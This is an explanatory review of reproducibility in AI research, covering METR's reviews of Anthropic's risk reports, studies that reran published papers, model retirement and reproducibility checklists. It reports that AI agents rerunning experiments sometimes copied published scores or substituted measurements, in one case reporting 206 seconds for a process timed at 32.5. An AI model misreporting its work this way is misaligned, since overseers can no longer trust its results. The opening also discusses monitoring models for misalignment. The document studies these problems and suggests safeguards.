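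METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show how much can depend on withheld material. These assessments draw on more than benchmark scores, but the difficulty for an outside reader is the same. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version. Examples withheld from the public led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

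Because the examples were withheld, even a careful reader of the public report would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring. Readers of the review have to take this on trust, since they can't see the examples either.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a favourable review harder to interpret, because the public can't know whether a company would have blocked a harsher one. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms.

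METR had broader access for its next reviews, published in November. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

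That right proved important in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than cutting evidence silently, because readers at least know how much of the argument they are missing. The table also went further than the general statement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

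According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Gated access is weakest for this kind of evidence, because the public gets one group's interpretation and can't find out whether another group would agree. Two teams disagreed about nine of 50 airline tasks, even though anyone could read them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine. A company that can't publish its logs could at least give two independent groups the same access, have them label the same sample separately, and let them publish their definitions and how often they agreed.

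## Attempts to rerun published studies

If authors share their code, prompts and outputs, other people should be able to get the same results. Several teams have tested this on groups of papers. Their success rates range from none of five studies to more than 90% of the scores they tried to reproduce, largely because the teams chose very different papers and counted success in different ways.

### Thirty highly cited AI papers

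Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. They searched the web for the original materials for the other 22, and found both code and data for seven and only data for 15. They did not ask any authors for help, because they thought the documentation should be enough.

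Each paper got at most 40 hours of work. An experiment was one method run on one dataset, so a single paper could contain dozens. A rerun matched if it gave the same output as the original experiment or led to the same conclusion.

| Authors shared | Papers | All finished experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No experiment finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
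| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting full and partial matches together, the team reproduced 6 of the 7 papers with code (86%) and 5 of the 15 without it (33%). The 95% Wilson intervals are 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, so they overlap. Fisher's exact test compares the two groups directly. If sharing code made no difference, the 11 reproduced papers would be a random half of the 22, and the probability that this half included at least six of the seven papers with code would be

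[C(11, 6) × C(11, 1) + C(11, 7)] / C(22, 7) ≈ 0.032

Doubling this, as in the sign test, gives p ≈ 0.06, just short of the usual threshold.

The result also depends on what counts as success. If only full matches count, the success rates are 5 of 7 and 1 of 15, and p falls to about 0.004. But one of those five papers was counted as a full match even though the team finished only one of its ten experiments. One of the data-only papers counted as a partial match although seven of its eight finished experiments failed.

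Part of the gap comes from the time limit. The team ran out of time on three of the five data-only papers without a result, and the other two papers did not explain their methods well enough. Writing code from a paper's description is slow, so a team with 200 hours per paper might have reproduced more of them. Researchers who release code may also be more careful in general, which could explain some of the gap. The study is still reasonable evidence that shared code makes results easier to reproduce, but the 86% and 33% figures are very rough.

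Gundersen and colleagues were surprised to find that poor code documentation did not predict failure. They reproduced all four papers that did not specify their random seeds and all three that did not make clear which version of the code they had used. Problems with data were more serious. The team could not reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one described, or any of the four that did not explain how the data were split for training and testing.

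However, this comparison is biased. Readers can notice a missing seed only in released code, and reproduction succeeded for six of the seven papers that released code. Code problems would therefore appear mostly in successful attempts even if they made reproduction somewhat harder. The finding is a good argument for releasing untidy code instead of none, but it doesn't show that documentation is unimportant.

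All these papers are also older than today's language models, and they mostly describe methods that a reader could run, or rewrite from scratch, on a public dataset. None of the attempts depended on the wording of a prompt or on a company keeping a model available. A language model is far too expensive to rebuild from its description, and Gundersen and colleagues warn that results from models with secret code and training data may be almost impossible to reproduce independently.

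### Software engineering studies that used commercial models

More relevant evidence comes from *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with ICSE 2024, a leading software engineering conference, where 78 of about 425 papers ran experiments with language models. Few of these had usable code, so the researchers added seven papers from another conference, ASE 2024, choosing only papers with a badge for sharing their materials.

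The researchers kept only the 69 of these 85 papers that used OpenAI's models, so that one set-up would work for all of them. Eighteen of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete, runnable code and data, but the researchers found on closer inspection that only five did.

They ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study, and paid about $590 in total. They then checked whether each published score fell within the middle 95% of the scores from their own runs. This table gives one example from each study:

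| Task | Published score | Middle 95% of new scores | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising Python code | 16.4 | 14.5 to 15.5 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Detecting security flaws | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing computer logs | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 | Partly reproduced |

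Angermeir and colleagues fully reproduced none of the five studies, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three. With so few studies, this result is compatible with a true rate of full reproduction from 0% to 43%.

Their test is harder to pass when scores are stable than when they are noisy. The log-parsing score in the table falls outside its range although the difference is tiny, while the score for detecting security flaws falls inside a range 28 points wide. Checking whether each study's conclusion held up is more useful. In the study of search patterns, 21 of 26 scores fell outside their ranges, but the main trends were the same. The code-summarising study had a much more serious failure, because its proposed method for improving prompts did worse in the new runs than the ordinary prompt for two of three programming languages.

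The mismatches don't prove that the original papers were wrong. Several authors had not recorded the exact model version in their paper or code, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to write missing evaluation code for one study. A different model version or a mistake in the new code could account for some of the differences.

The most common obstacles among the 18 papers were missing files and unspecified or conflicting versions of software libraries, each affecting six papers. Five papers had bugs such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, five relied on a withdrawn model, and four had inadequate instructions. Some papers had several of these problems, and the researchers fixed a few. Withdrawn models were the only major obstacle specific to commercial language models. The others also occur in ordinary software, and authors could catch many of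 them by asking a colleague to run the code on a clean machine before publication.

Differences in method may explain why these obstacles seem to contradict the finding that poor code documentation did not matter. Gundersen and colleagues had up to 40 hours per paper and were willing to write large missing parts themselves, while Angermeir and colleagues rejected papers whose code was too incomplete to recover.

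### What a badge predicts

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has badges that conferences can award to papers for their research materials. "Artifacts Available" means the authors have archived the materials permanently. "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" means reviewers found them complete, working and documented well enough for others to build on.

Eighteen of the 85 papers had at least one badge. This group only partly overlaps with the 18 that seemed fit to rerun. Angermeir and colleagues give the number with the Reusable badge as 15 in one place and 16 in another. Eight of these no longer met the badge's requirements a year later: four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not work, and one lacked sufficient instructions. Of three papers with only the Available badge, one had already lost its materials because the online storage had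 expired.

Badges did not predict success among the five studies that ran, but five studies are too few to show whether they do in general. Three had an Evaluated badge, and the team partly reproduced one of them. It also partly reproduced one of the two that lacked that badge.

Most of the badged materials had not changed since 2024. The reviewers may have missed some faults. Other materials may have worked in 2024 and stopped working when a library changed or a company withdrew a model. A badge with a date, a list of exact software versions and a record of what the reviewer ran would help readers distinguish faults the reviewers missed from problems that arose later.

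### The withdrawal of code-davinci-002

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access to its Codex programming models on 23 March. The most widely used was code-davinci-002. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, probably an underestimate. The Decoder pointed out that nobody could download Codex and run it on their own machine.

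Accounts of when code-davinci-002 disappeared differ because OpenAI delayed the shutdown after complaints and let researchers apply for continued access. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault in the model on 2 June 2023, so some people were still using it then. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), a study of students working with Codex, was under way when OpenAI announced the shutdown. It dates the final withdrawal to early 2024, which agrees with the January date from Biderman and colleagues. Many researchers had lost access well before that. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reported that the loss of the model had made an earlier paper by the same team difficult to reproduce.

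OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5. This may work for a programmer, but someone checking a paper can't tell whether a different score comes from an error in the original result or a difference between the models. Angermeir and colleagues ran into this problem with the code-summarising study. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, so nobody could repeat them, and the rest used an unspecified version of GPT-3.5.

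Their own reruns are now hard to repeat too, because they used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0613, for which OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027.

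Model retirement is a common problem in medical research. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched abstracts for the 50 language models that biomedical researchers used most, and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

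That 42% is already too low, because GPT-4o, which accounts for about 15% of the mentions, had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates. Most of the papers that mention it probably appeared less than two years before January 2027, which would bring the total to roughly half or more.

Some studies remain useful after the model they tested is withdrawn. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept closed models for showing that something is possible, because one well-recorded case is enough. They are much more sceptical of using closed models to measure or compare performance, since readers will want to know whether the result still holds. They recommend open-weight models for this work. Researchers should still record their software and hardware, and save a copy of the model because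 the developer can replace or remove the files.

### Changes under the same name

A company can also change a model without withdrawing it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes changes in how a company delivers a model from cases where it replaces the model but keeps the name. Researchers may not notice either change because their code still runs, whereas calling a withdrawn model produces an error message.

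Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues note that performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between versions. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

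Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the single letter "x" to a model, ask for one token in reply, and save the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results for each token. They do the same at a later date and compute

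S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two dates and m is the number of tokens. To find out whether S is larger than chance would explain, they shuffle all the replies between the two dates many times and recompute it. If S is larger for the real dates than for nearly all the shuffled ones, something has probably changed.

In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 MMLU questions.

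Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in services that ran open-weight models. A researcher who pays a company to run an open model therefore can't count on it staying the same, as a saved copy would. The figures don't show that open models change more often, because the method needs log-probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Like the DiFR test, the method detects a difference but doesn't measure its effect on benchmark scores, so it is most useful as a warning to rerun a few benchmark items before comparing new results with old ones.

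### One researcher's audit of a ranking

Authors can also check their own conclusions before others try to repeat the work. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they described a prompt's structure, then looked for ways the ranking could be wrong.

Each model read a prompt several times and each time listed the rules and conditions in it. Sarkar measured the agreement between two lists as the number of entries they shared divided by the number of different entries across both. If one run lists A, B and C and another lists B, C and D, the agreement is 2/4, or 0.5. To test the ranking, Sarkar bootstrapped it, re-ranking the models on 10,000 resampled sets of prompts.

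| Model | Prompts | Average agreement | Kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

This measure is strict, because a model fails it by moving a single place, even when it is almost tied with its neighbour. Still, although the last place is secure, there is little reason to expect the top model to stay first, especially since it completed only three prompts.

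Some conclusions also depended on choices that Sarkar had not written down. Sarkar had tested some prompts more than once and had to decide which results to keep. Two reasonable rules for doing this gave different figures for four of the eight models. A model gave the same list every time in 28% of cases under one rule and 20% under the other. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance as a percentage, but the code treated it as a fixed amount. Switching between the two changed the number of cases that appeared to settle early from 50 to 80 out of 98.

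Sarkar also withdrew a claim that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible. The program ended any request after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, so it may have cut the models off while they were still reasoning. By the time Sarkar suspected this, the provider had retired the models, and the cause is still unknown.

Sarkar audited seven claims and assumptions, and only the finding that gpt-oss:120b ranked last remained well supported. Four of the eight models had disappeared from the provider's service within ten weeks of the measurements. Sarkar could check the other results only because the study had saved 293 raw outputs.

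This was a small study of an unusual task, so it can't show how often other rankings would fail. Sarkar's conclusion that nobody can rerun the study is slightly too strong. The models are open, so someone with a saved copy and enough computing power could still run them, though perhaps not with the provider's exact settings. The audit is most useful as an example of how much an author can find without collecting new data. An outsider with the published code would have repeated the same undocumented choices and obtained the same ranking.

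### Reruns by AI agents

Reruns have been rare partly because they take so much skilled work, much of which AI agents can now do. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had one agent work through a paper's code and prepare a better package for the next agent. The package contains repaired code, instructions for installing the right software, a script that launches each experiment, and a guide explaining every correction and unclear choice.

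At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, 241 spotlight papers had code and were not purely theoretical. Wang and colleagues drew 50 of these at random, then dropped 14 for missing materials, excessive computing needs or reliance on closed models. They took 1,463 scores from the main results tables of the other 36. Five people, working separately with help from coding agents, then tried to reproduce each score.

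For each score, the researchers computed the average x̄ and standard deviation s of the five attempts. A new result matches if it falls within

x̄ ± 2.78 s √(1 + 1/5)

or within 1% of x̄ if that range is wider. The 1/5 allows for the uncertainty in an average of only five runs. If the five attempts average 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, any result from about 78.5 to 81.5 counts. The published score itself met this test in 1,029 cases, or 70%, and only these went into the main experiment.

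Four AI models then tried to reproduce the 1,029 scores, either from the authors' original code or from the refined package. The average success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the refined package. Claude Opus 5, the best with the original code, improved from 89.2% to 94.7%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, improved from 67.6% to 90.8%. All four models exceeded 90% with the refined package, so most of the difference between them with the original code came from how well each could fill in what the authors had left out.

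The success rate would be lower for ordinary papers, because the researchers had removed every score that people could not reproduce. If the agents had failed on all the removed scores, they would have reproduced 65% of the original 1,463 scores with the refined packages and 54% with the original code. These are lower limits, since the agents might have reproduced a few of the removed scores. On 45 tasks from CORE-Bench, an existing test of rerunning published code, refined packages raised the success rate only from 62% to 73%.

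Some of the repairs corrected serious mistakes. One paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. When Gemini ran it, the model's error measure was 8.90, compared with the paper's 2.30. After the repair, it was 2.29. Someone with only the original code might have concluded that the paper's result was false.

In a smaller test with 287 scores, removing the guide from the package lowered success from 93.0% to 89.2%, and removing the repaired code lowered it to 87.8%. This test is better evidence on documentation than the comparison from Gundersen and colleagues, because it kept the papers and the model the same.

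### What cheap reruns change

Preparing a refined package cost about $140 per paper in model fees, and each later rerun cost roughly $9 to $80, depending on the model. Computing costs were extra, and some experiments needed several expensive chips. Even so, authors could afford to have an agent rerun their main results before submitting a paper, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A conference could do the same for the papers it accepts. This would show that the code worked on a particular date, which current badges do not guarantee.

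Easy reruns also make it practical to change one part of an experiment at a time, which was Gundersen's reason for favouring full sharing. Once a script can launch the experiment, an agent can do this many times.

The agents need supervision, because they can see the published score and may report it without doing the work. Wang and colleagues used a separate AI auditor to look for copied numbers and substituted measurements. When Gemini worked from the original code, the auditor rejected 173 of its 869 matching scores. In one case, an agent reported an estimate of 206 seconds for a process it had timed at 32.5 seconds. People checked 818 results and found 39 that were invalid, including eight that the main auditor had missed.

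If a paper doesn't explain how its authors combined several numbers, an agent preparing the package with access to the published answer may choose the method that produces it. One paper didn't make clear whether to add four values or average them. An agent working from the original code added them and got 60, while the refined package specified the average, which gave 15. The authors had probably averaged them too, but agreement with the published score is weaker evidence when the score may have influenced the method. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by making the agent write down its plan before running the experiment and record every unclear choice, so a reader can check the reasons.

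The experiment also covered only the scores of each paper's own method, not those of the competing methods in the same table. A paper usually claims that its method is better than others, and reproducing only that method's scores doesn't check this claim. An agent could rerun the competing methods too, at additional cost, but it would need instructions to look for copied scores and unequal tuning as well as to check whether the scores match.

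Wang and colleagues excluded papers that needed closed models, which left out the kind of research that is hardest to repeat. Commercial models accounted for 78% of the model mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues found in biomedical papers. Once a company withdraws a model, an agent can't rerun a study that used it and can only re-score the saved outputs, if the authors published them.

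## Surveys of papers before and after reproducibility checklists

Other researchers can rerun or re-score a study only if its authors shared the materials. Since 2019, several conferences have pressed authors to share more, mainly through reproducibility checklists, on which authors state whether their paper gives its code, data, settings and similar details. Authors now report much more than they did ten years ago, but the improvement began before the checklists, and nobody has tested whether papers written under a checklist are more likely to be correct.

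### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked researchers to release the code for their accepted papers, required every author to complete a checklist, and invited other researchers to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require code for experiments with a new algorithm, and authors could wait until the final version of the paper to submit it. The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. However, ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 without a checklist. It had encouraged authors to submit code and said that reviewers would take this into account. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase at NeurIPS came from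 the checklist, the code policy or a general trend.

At submission, about 40% of authors said on the form that they had provided code. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the others, but a "yes" on the form is an unreliable measure of what a paper contains. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases and found it useful in 1,315.

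In their answers about statistics, authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but they marked error bars as "not applicable" in 36%. Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many authors who ran experiments must have thought that error bars didn't apply.

When the conference asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission, 34% said yes. The other 66% either said no or said they hadn't read the answers. Reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores on average. The answers may have reassured them, or good papers may have come with carefully completed checklists.

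For the reproducibility challenge, volunteers, many of them students doing a course project, signed up to check 173 papers, roughly 12% of those accepted. The organisers reviewed 84 of their reports. Because the volunteers chose their own papers and the organisers didn't reduce the reports to a success rate, the challenge can't show whether NeurIPS papers had become easier to reproduce. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the work.

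### Checklist answers from four language conferences

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) is the largest study of the forms themselves. It covers 10,405 anonymous forms from EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, all leading conferences on language processing. Authors had to complete the form but could answer "no" to any item and still submit the paper.

Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist responses with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had already checked by hand for ten of the items. Eight of the ten were more common after the checklist was introduced, including summary statistics such as averages and error bars. This is some evidence that reporting improved, but researchers inspected the 2018 papers, while authors reported the later figures themselves. If authors overclaimed as often as they seem to have done at NeurIPS,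 that alone could produce a modest rise. The answers also barely changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement had stopped by 2021.

On average, 46% of submissions claimed to link to their code. This would fall to about 33% if the NeurIPS rate of unconfirmed claims applied.

Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the checklist. Readers could not spot this because the conferences did not publish the completed checklists. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing them, which ACL planned to do in 2023.

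When papers were grouped by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). The link is weaker for individual papers, because grouping averages away most of the differences between them. For individual checklist items, the acceptance rate of papers answering "yes" was on average only 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate.

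Reviewers at NAACL and ACL also rated each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 5. Papers whose authors claimed to share code scored 0.30 points higher than the rest, a difference of about 8% and the largest for any checklist item. Yet the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate, so authors gained little by having their code ready at submission.

### Why a higher rating doesn't show that sharing helps

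The review form asked whether other researchers would "be able to reproduce or verify the results", and reviewers predicted the answer without running the experiments. They could also see the checklist, including the answer about code, so part of the 0.30-point gap may reflect only that answer. A paper could get a high rating even if its code crashed on every other machine.

Even if the ratings were accurate, the gap could come from confounding, which means that some third factor affects both of the things being compared. Careful teams may be more likely to share code and also more likely to write a clear paper. Suppose 100 papers come from careful teams and 100 from hurried ones. Reviewers give every careful paper 4.0 and every hurried paper 3.4, with or without code. If 80 careful teams and 30 hurried teams share their code, the averages are

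with code: (80 × 4.0 + 30 × 3.4) / 110 ≈ 3.84

without code: (20 × 4.0 + 70 × 3.4) / 90 ≈ 3.53

The gap is 0.30 points, the same as in the real data, although in this example the code has no effect on any rating.

Submissions that collected new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the others and slightly lower reproducibility ratings, even though most of their authors said they had described the data carefully. New datasets may just be harder to reproduce.

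Studies that repeat experiments are also open to confounding. Pineau and colleagues cite work by Raff in which 85% of results were reproduced when the original authors helped, and 4% when they didn't reply. The help was probably valuable, but authors who knew their results were sound may also have been more willing to reply.

### Eleven years of conference papers

Self-reported forms can't show what authors did before the forms existed. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, avoided this problem by examining the papers themselves. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check the text of 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for seven items: pseudocode, open code, open datasets, the division of the data for training and testing, hardware, software versions and the experimental set-up. They also had the model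 quote the passage that supported each answer. Removing theoretical papers left 52,328.

| Share of experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both open code and open datasets | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

People then checked 160 randomly chosen papers. The published error rates imply that the model found open code in 81 of them and the people in 74. The percentages may therefore be a little too high, but errors of this size could not have produced a fivefold rise.

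A more serious limitation is that "open code" only means the paper mentions a link. Nobody checked whether the links worked or the code was complete. Angermeir and colleagues examined 18 software engineering studies that seemed to come with everything needed, and only five were fit to run.

To look for an effect of checklists, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to each item's yearly percentages before a conference introduced its checklist and another to the percentages afterwards. If the checklist helped, the line should rise faster after it. These are the slopes for two of the items, in percentage points per year, with the number of items whose slope increased:

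| Conference and first year of checklist | Open code, before → after | Hardware, before → after | Items with a higher slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2019 | 5.04 → 4.91 | 0.81 → 11.74 | 5 of 7 |
| AAAI, 2021 | 4.47 → 4.42 | 1.05 → 1.92 | 1 of 7 |
| IJCAI, 2021 | 4.80 → 5.20 | −0.34 → 1.23 | 4 of 7 |
| ICLR, 2022 (optional statement) | 4.92 → 0.00 | 1.62 → 2.17 | 3 of 7 |
| ICML, 2023 | 5.67 → 1.42 | 1.56 → 7.35 | 2 of 7 |

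The slope increased in 15 of the 35 cases. If each case were a coin toss, 15 or more increases would occur 84% of the time, so there is no sign of a general acceleration. Some conferences did not ask about all seven items, which might have hidden an effect, but the slope also increased in fewer than half of the cases where the conference did ask (12 of 26).

Across all the papers, the slope for open code rose from 4.24 points a year before 2019 to 5.76 afterwards, but at NeurIPS it fell slightly. The overall rise therefore does not by itself show that the NeurIPS checklist sped up code sharing.

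This comparison has several weaknesses. It counts a tiny change in slope the same as a huge one, and it treats the 35 cases as independent although many come from the same papers. ICML's second line is based on only two years of data. Some items also had little room to improve, such as open datasets, which had already reached 91% by 2024.

A constant slope doesn't rule out a benefit, because growth in sharing might have slowed without the checklists. Researchers also submit to more than one of these conferences, so habits learned at NeurIPS could have spread to ICML before ICML had a checklist. Some may have chosen a conference because of its rules. The mix of authors changed too, as the number of papers grew tenfold and the share with an author from industry fell from its peak between 2018 and 2021. The study is good evidence that sharing was increasing before the checklists, but much weaker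 evidence about what would have happened without them.

### Hardware reporting at NeurIPS

Hardware reporting is the clearest exception. Its slope rose at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS it went from less than 1 point a year to nearly 12. The NeurIPS checklist asks about computing resources, and authors can answer by adding a sentence that names their chips. Preparing code for release can take days, so a checklist would plausibly have more effect on hardware reporting than on code sharing.

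Some of this increase could be measurement error. NeurIPS papers may include the completed checklist, and a language model reading the whole paper could mistake text in the checklist for a description of the hardware. For example, *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) answers "no" to the checklist question about computing resources and explains that its experiments were "not large scale".

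The hand-checked sample suggests such mistakes were uncommon. Its error rates imply that the model labeled about 57 papers as giving hardware details and was wrong about three of them. But the sample covered all five conferences, so it included few NeurIPS papers from the years after the checklist. The increase at NeurIPS is probably mostly real and may well be due to the checklist. Knowing the hardware helps people rerun an experiment, but it doesn't make the original result more likely to be correct.

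### The estimate that 64% of papers are reproducible

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They did not rerun any of the papers. They took the success rates from the study by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, which were 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data only, and applied them to the share of papers in each group. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only open data, which gives

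0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

(The two 64% figures are equal by coincidence.) The calculation assumes that papers with code are much more reproducible, so the estimate must rise as more authors share code. The estimate is therefore not evidence that sharing code helps.

Those rates came from only 22 older papers, of which the team reproduced 11 at least in part. Applying the overall rate of 50% to both groups, as if code made no difference, gives an estimate of 46% for 2024. If only full matches count as successes, the rates are 5 out of 7 and 1 out of 15, and the estimate is about 48%. The estimate is 35% using the lower ends of the two original confidence intervals and 78% using the upper ends.

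The remaining 9% of papers used private data. The researchers say they excluded these papers, but the formula counts them in the total with a success rate of zero. Leaving them out would raise the 2024 estimate to 70%.

A more basic problem is that the success rates may have changed. The few authors who released code in 2014 may have been unusually careful, but by 2024 most authors released it. If less careful authors now share code too, 86% is probably too high for this group. But better software tools may also have made code easier to rerun. Only new reruns could show which effect is larger.

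### What papers on language model systems leave out

These large surveys provide little evidence about the rules for evaluating language models. Coakley and colleagues left out the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, and none of their seven items covers prompts, model outputs or error bars.

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, looked for these materials in 55 papers from 2022 to 2025. Most of the papers describe pipelines, which are systems that combine several steps. One common type searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. Others are agents that use tools, or chains in which the output of one prompt goes into the next. The researchers searched each paper, its appendices and any linked code for eight kinds of material. These were the most common gaps:

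| Material | Share of papers with the gap |
|---|---|
| Randomness controls (seeds, number of runs or sampling method) | 75% |
| Records of intermediate steps | 61% |
| Prompts or instructions for grading | 37% |
| Complete description of the tools | 34% |
| Judge model and its settings | 27% |

On average, papers fully provided 3.2 of the eight. Systems that search documents did best, with 3.7, and prompt chains did worst, with 2.5.

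Pattnayak and Bhatia then took 20 of the papers and tried to work out the complete evaluation set-up from the text and appendices, without the code. They succeeded for two, or 10% (95% Wilson interval 3% to 30%). Missing randomness controls were an obstacle in 80% of the papers, incomplete prompts in 60%, and incomplete sampling settings in 60%.

Even those two successes are doubtful. The stated rule required every necessary part to be fully specified, but according to the researchers' table, none of the 20 papers fully specified the base model, so the researchers must have accepted some partial descriptions.

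None of the 20 papers in this test gave its prompts in full, whereas the wider audit, which included linked code, found complete prompts in roughly two thirds of the papers on each main type of pipeline. Many authors had probably put their prompts in the code and only described them in the paper. If so, this further supports the advice from Biderman and colleagues to share the code itself.

The percentages are only a rough guide to the field. The researchers do not say that they chose the papers at random, and some don't fit their criteria, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper arguing that small models are the future of AI agents. The researchers also counted ambiguous cases as missing, which makes the gaps look larger.

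ReproEvalCard itself is a form with ten fields. It asks authors for:

- the type of system, and the base model with its version and sampling settings
- the prompts for generating and for grading answers, and the judge's settings
- the document collection, in the version the system searched, and the tools with their interfaces
- records of the intermediate steps
- the metrics, the method of combining scores, and the seeds and number of runs.

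The card has no separate field for a standard error or confidence interval, so an author could complete every field and still report a two-point lead without indicating whether it is due to chance. The researchers filled in a card for one existing paper, but they did not test whether authors who use the card produce evaluations that are easier to reproduce.

### Omissions that start in the software

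Authors may leave information out because their software doesn't report it. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing language models. None reported the number of failed, broken or skipped runs next to the main score. In most cases the software dropped failures without counting them, and in some it treated them as ordinary wrong answers.

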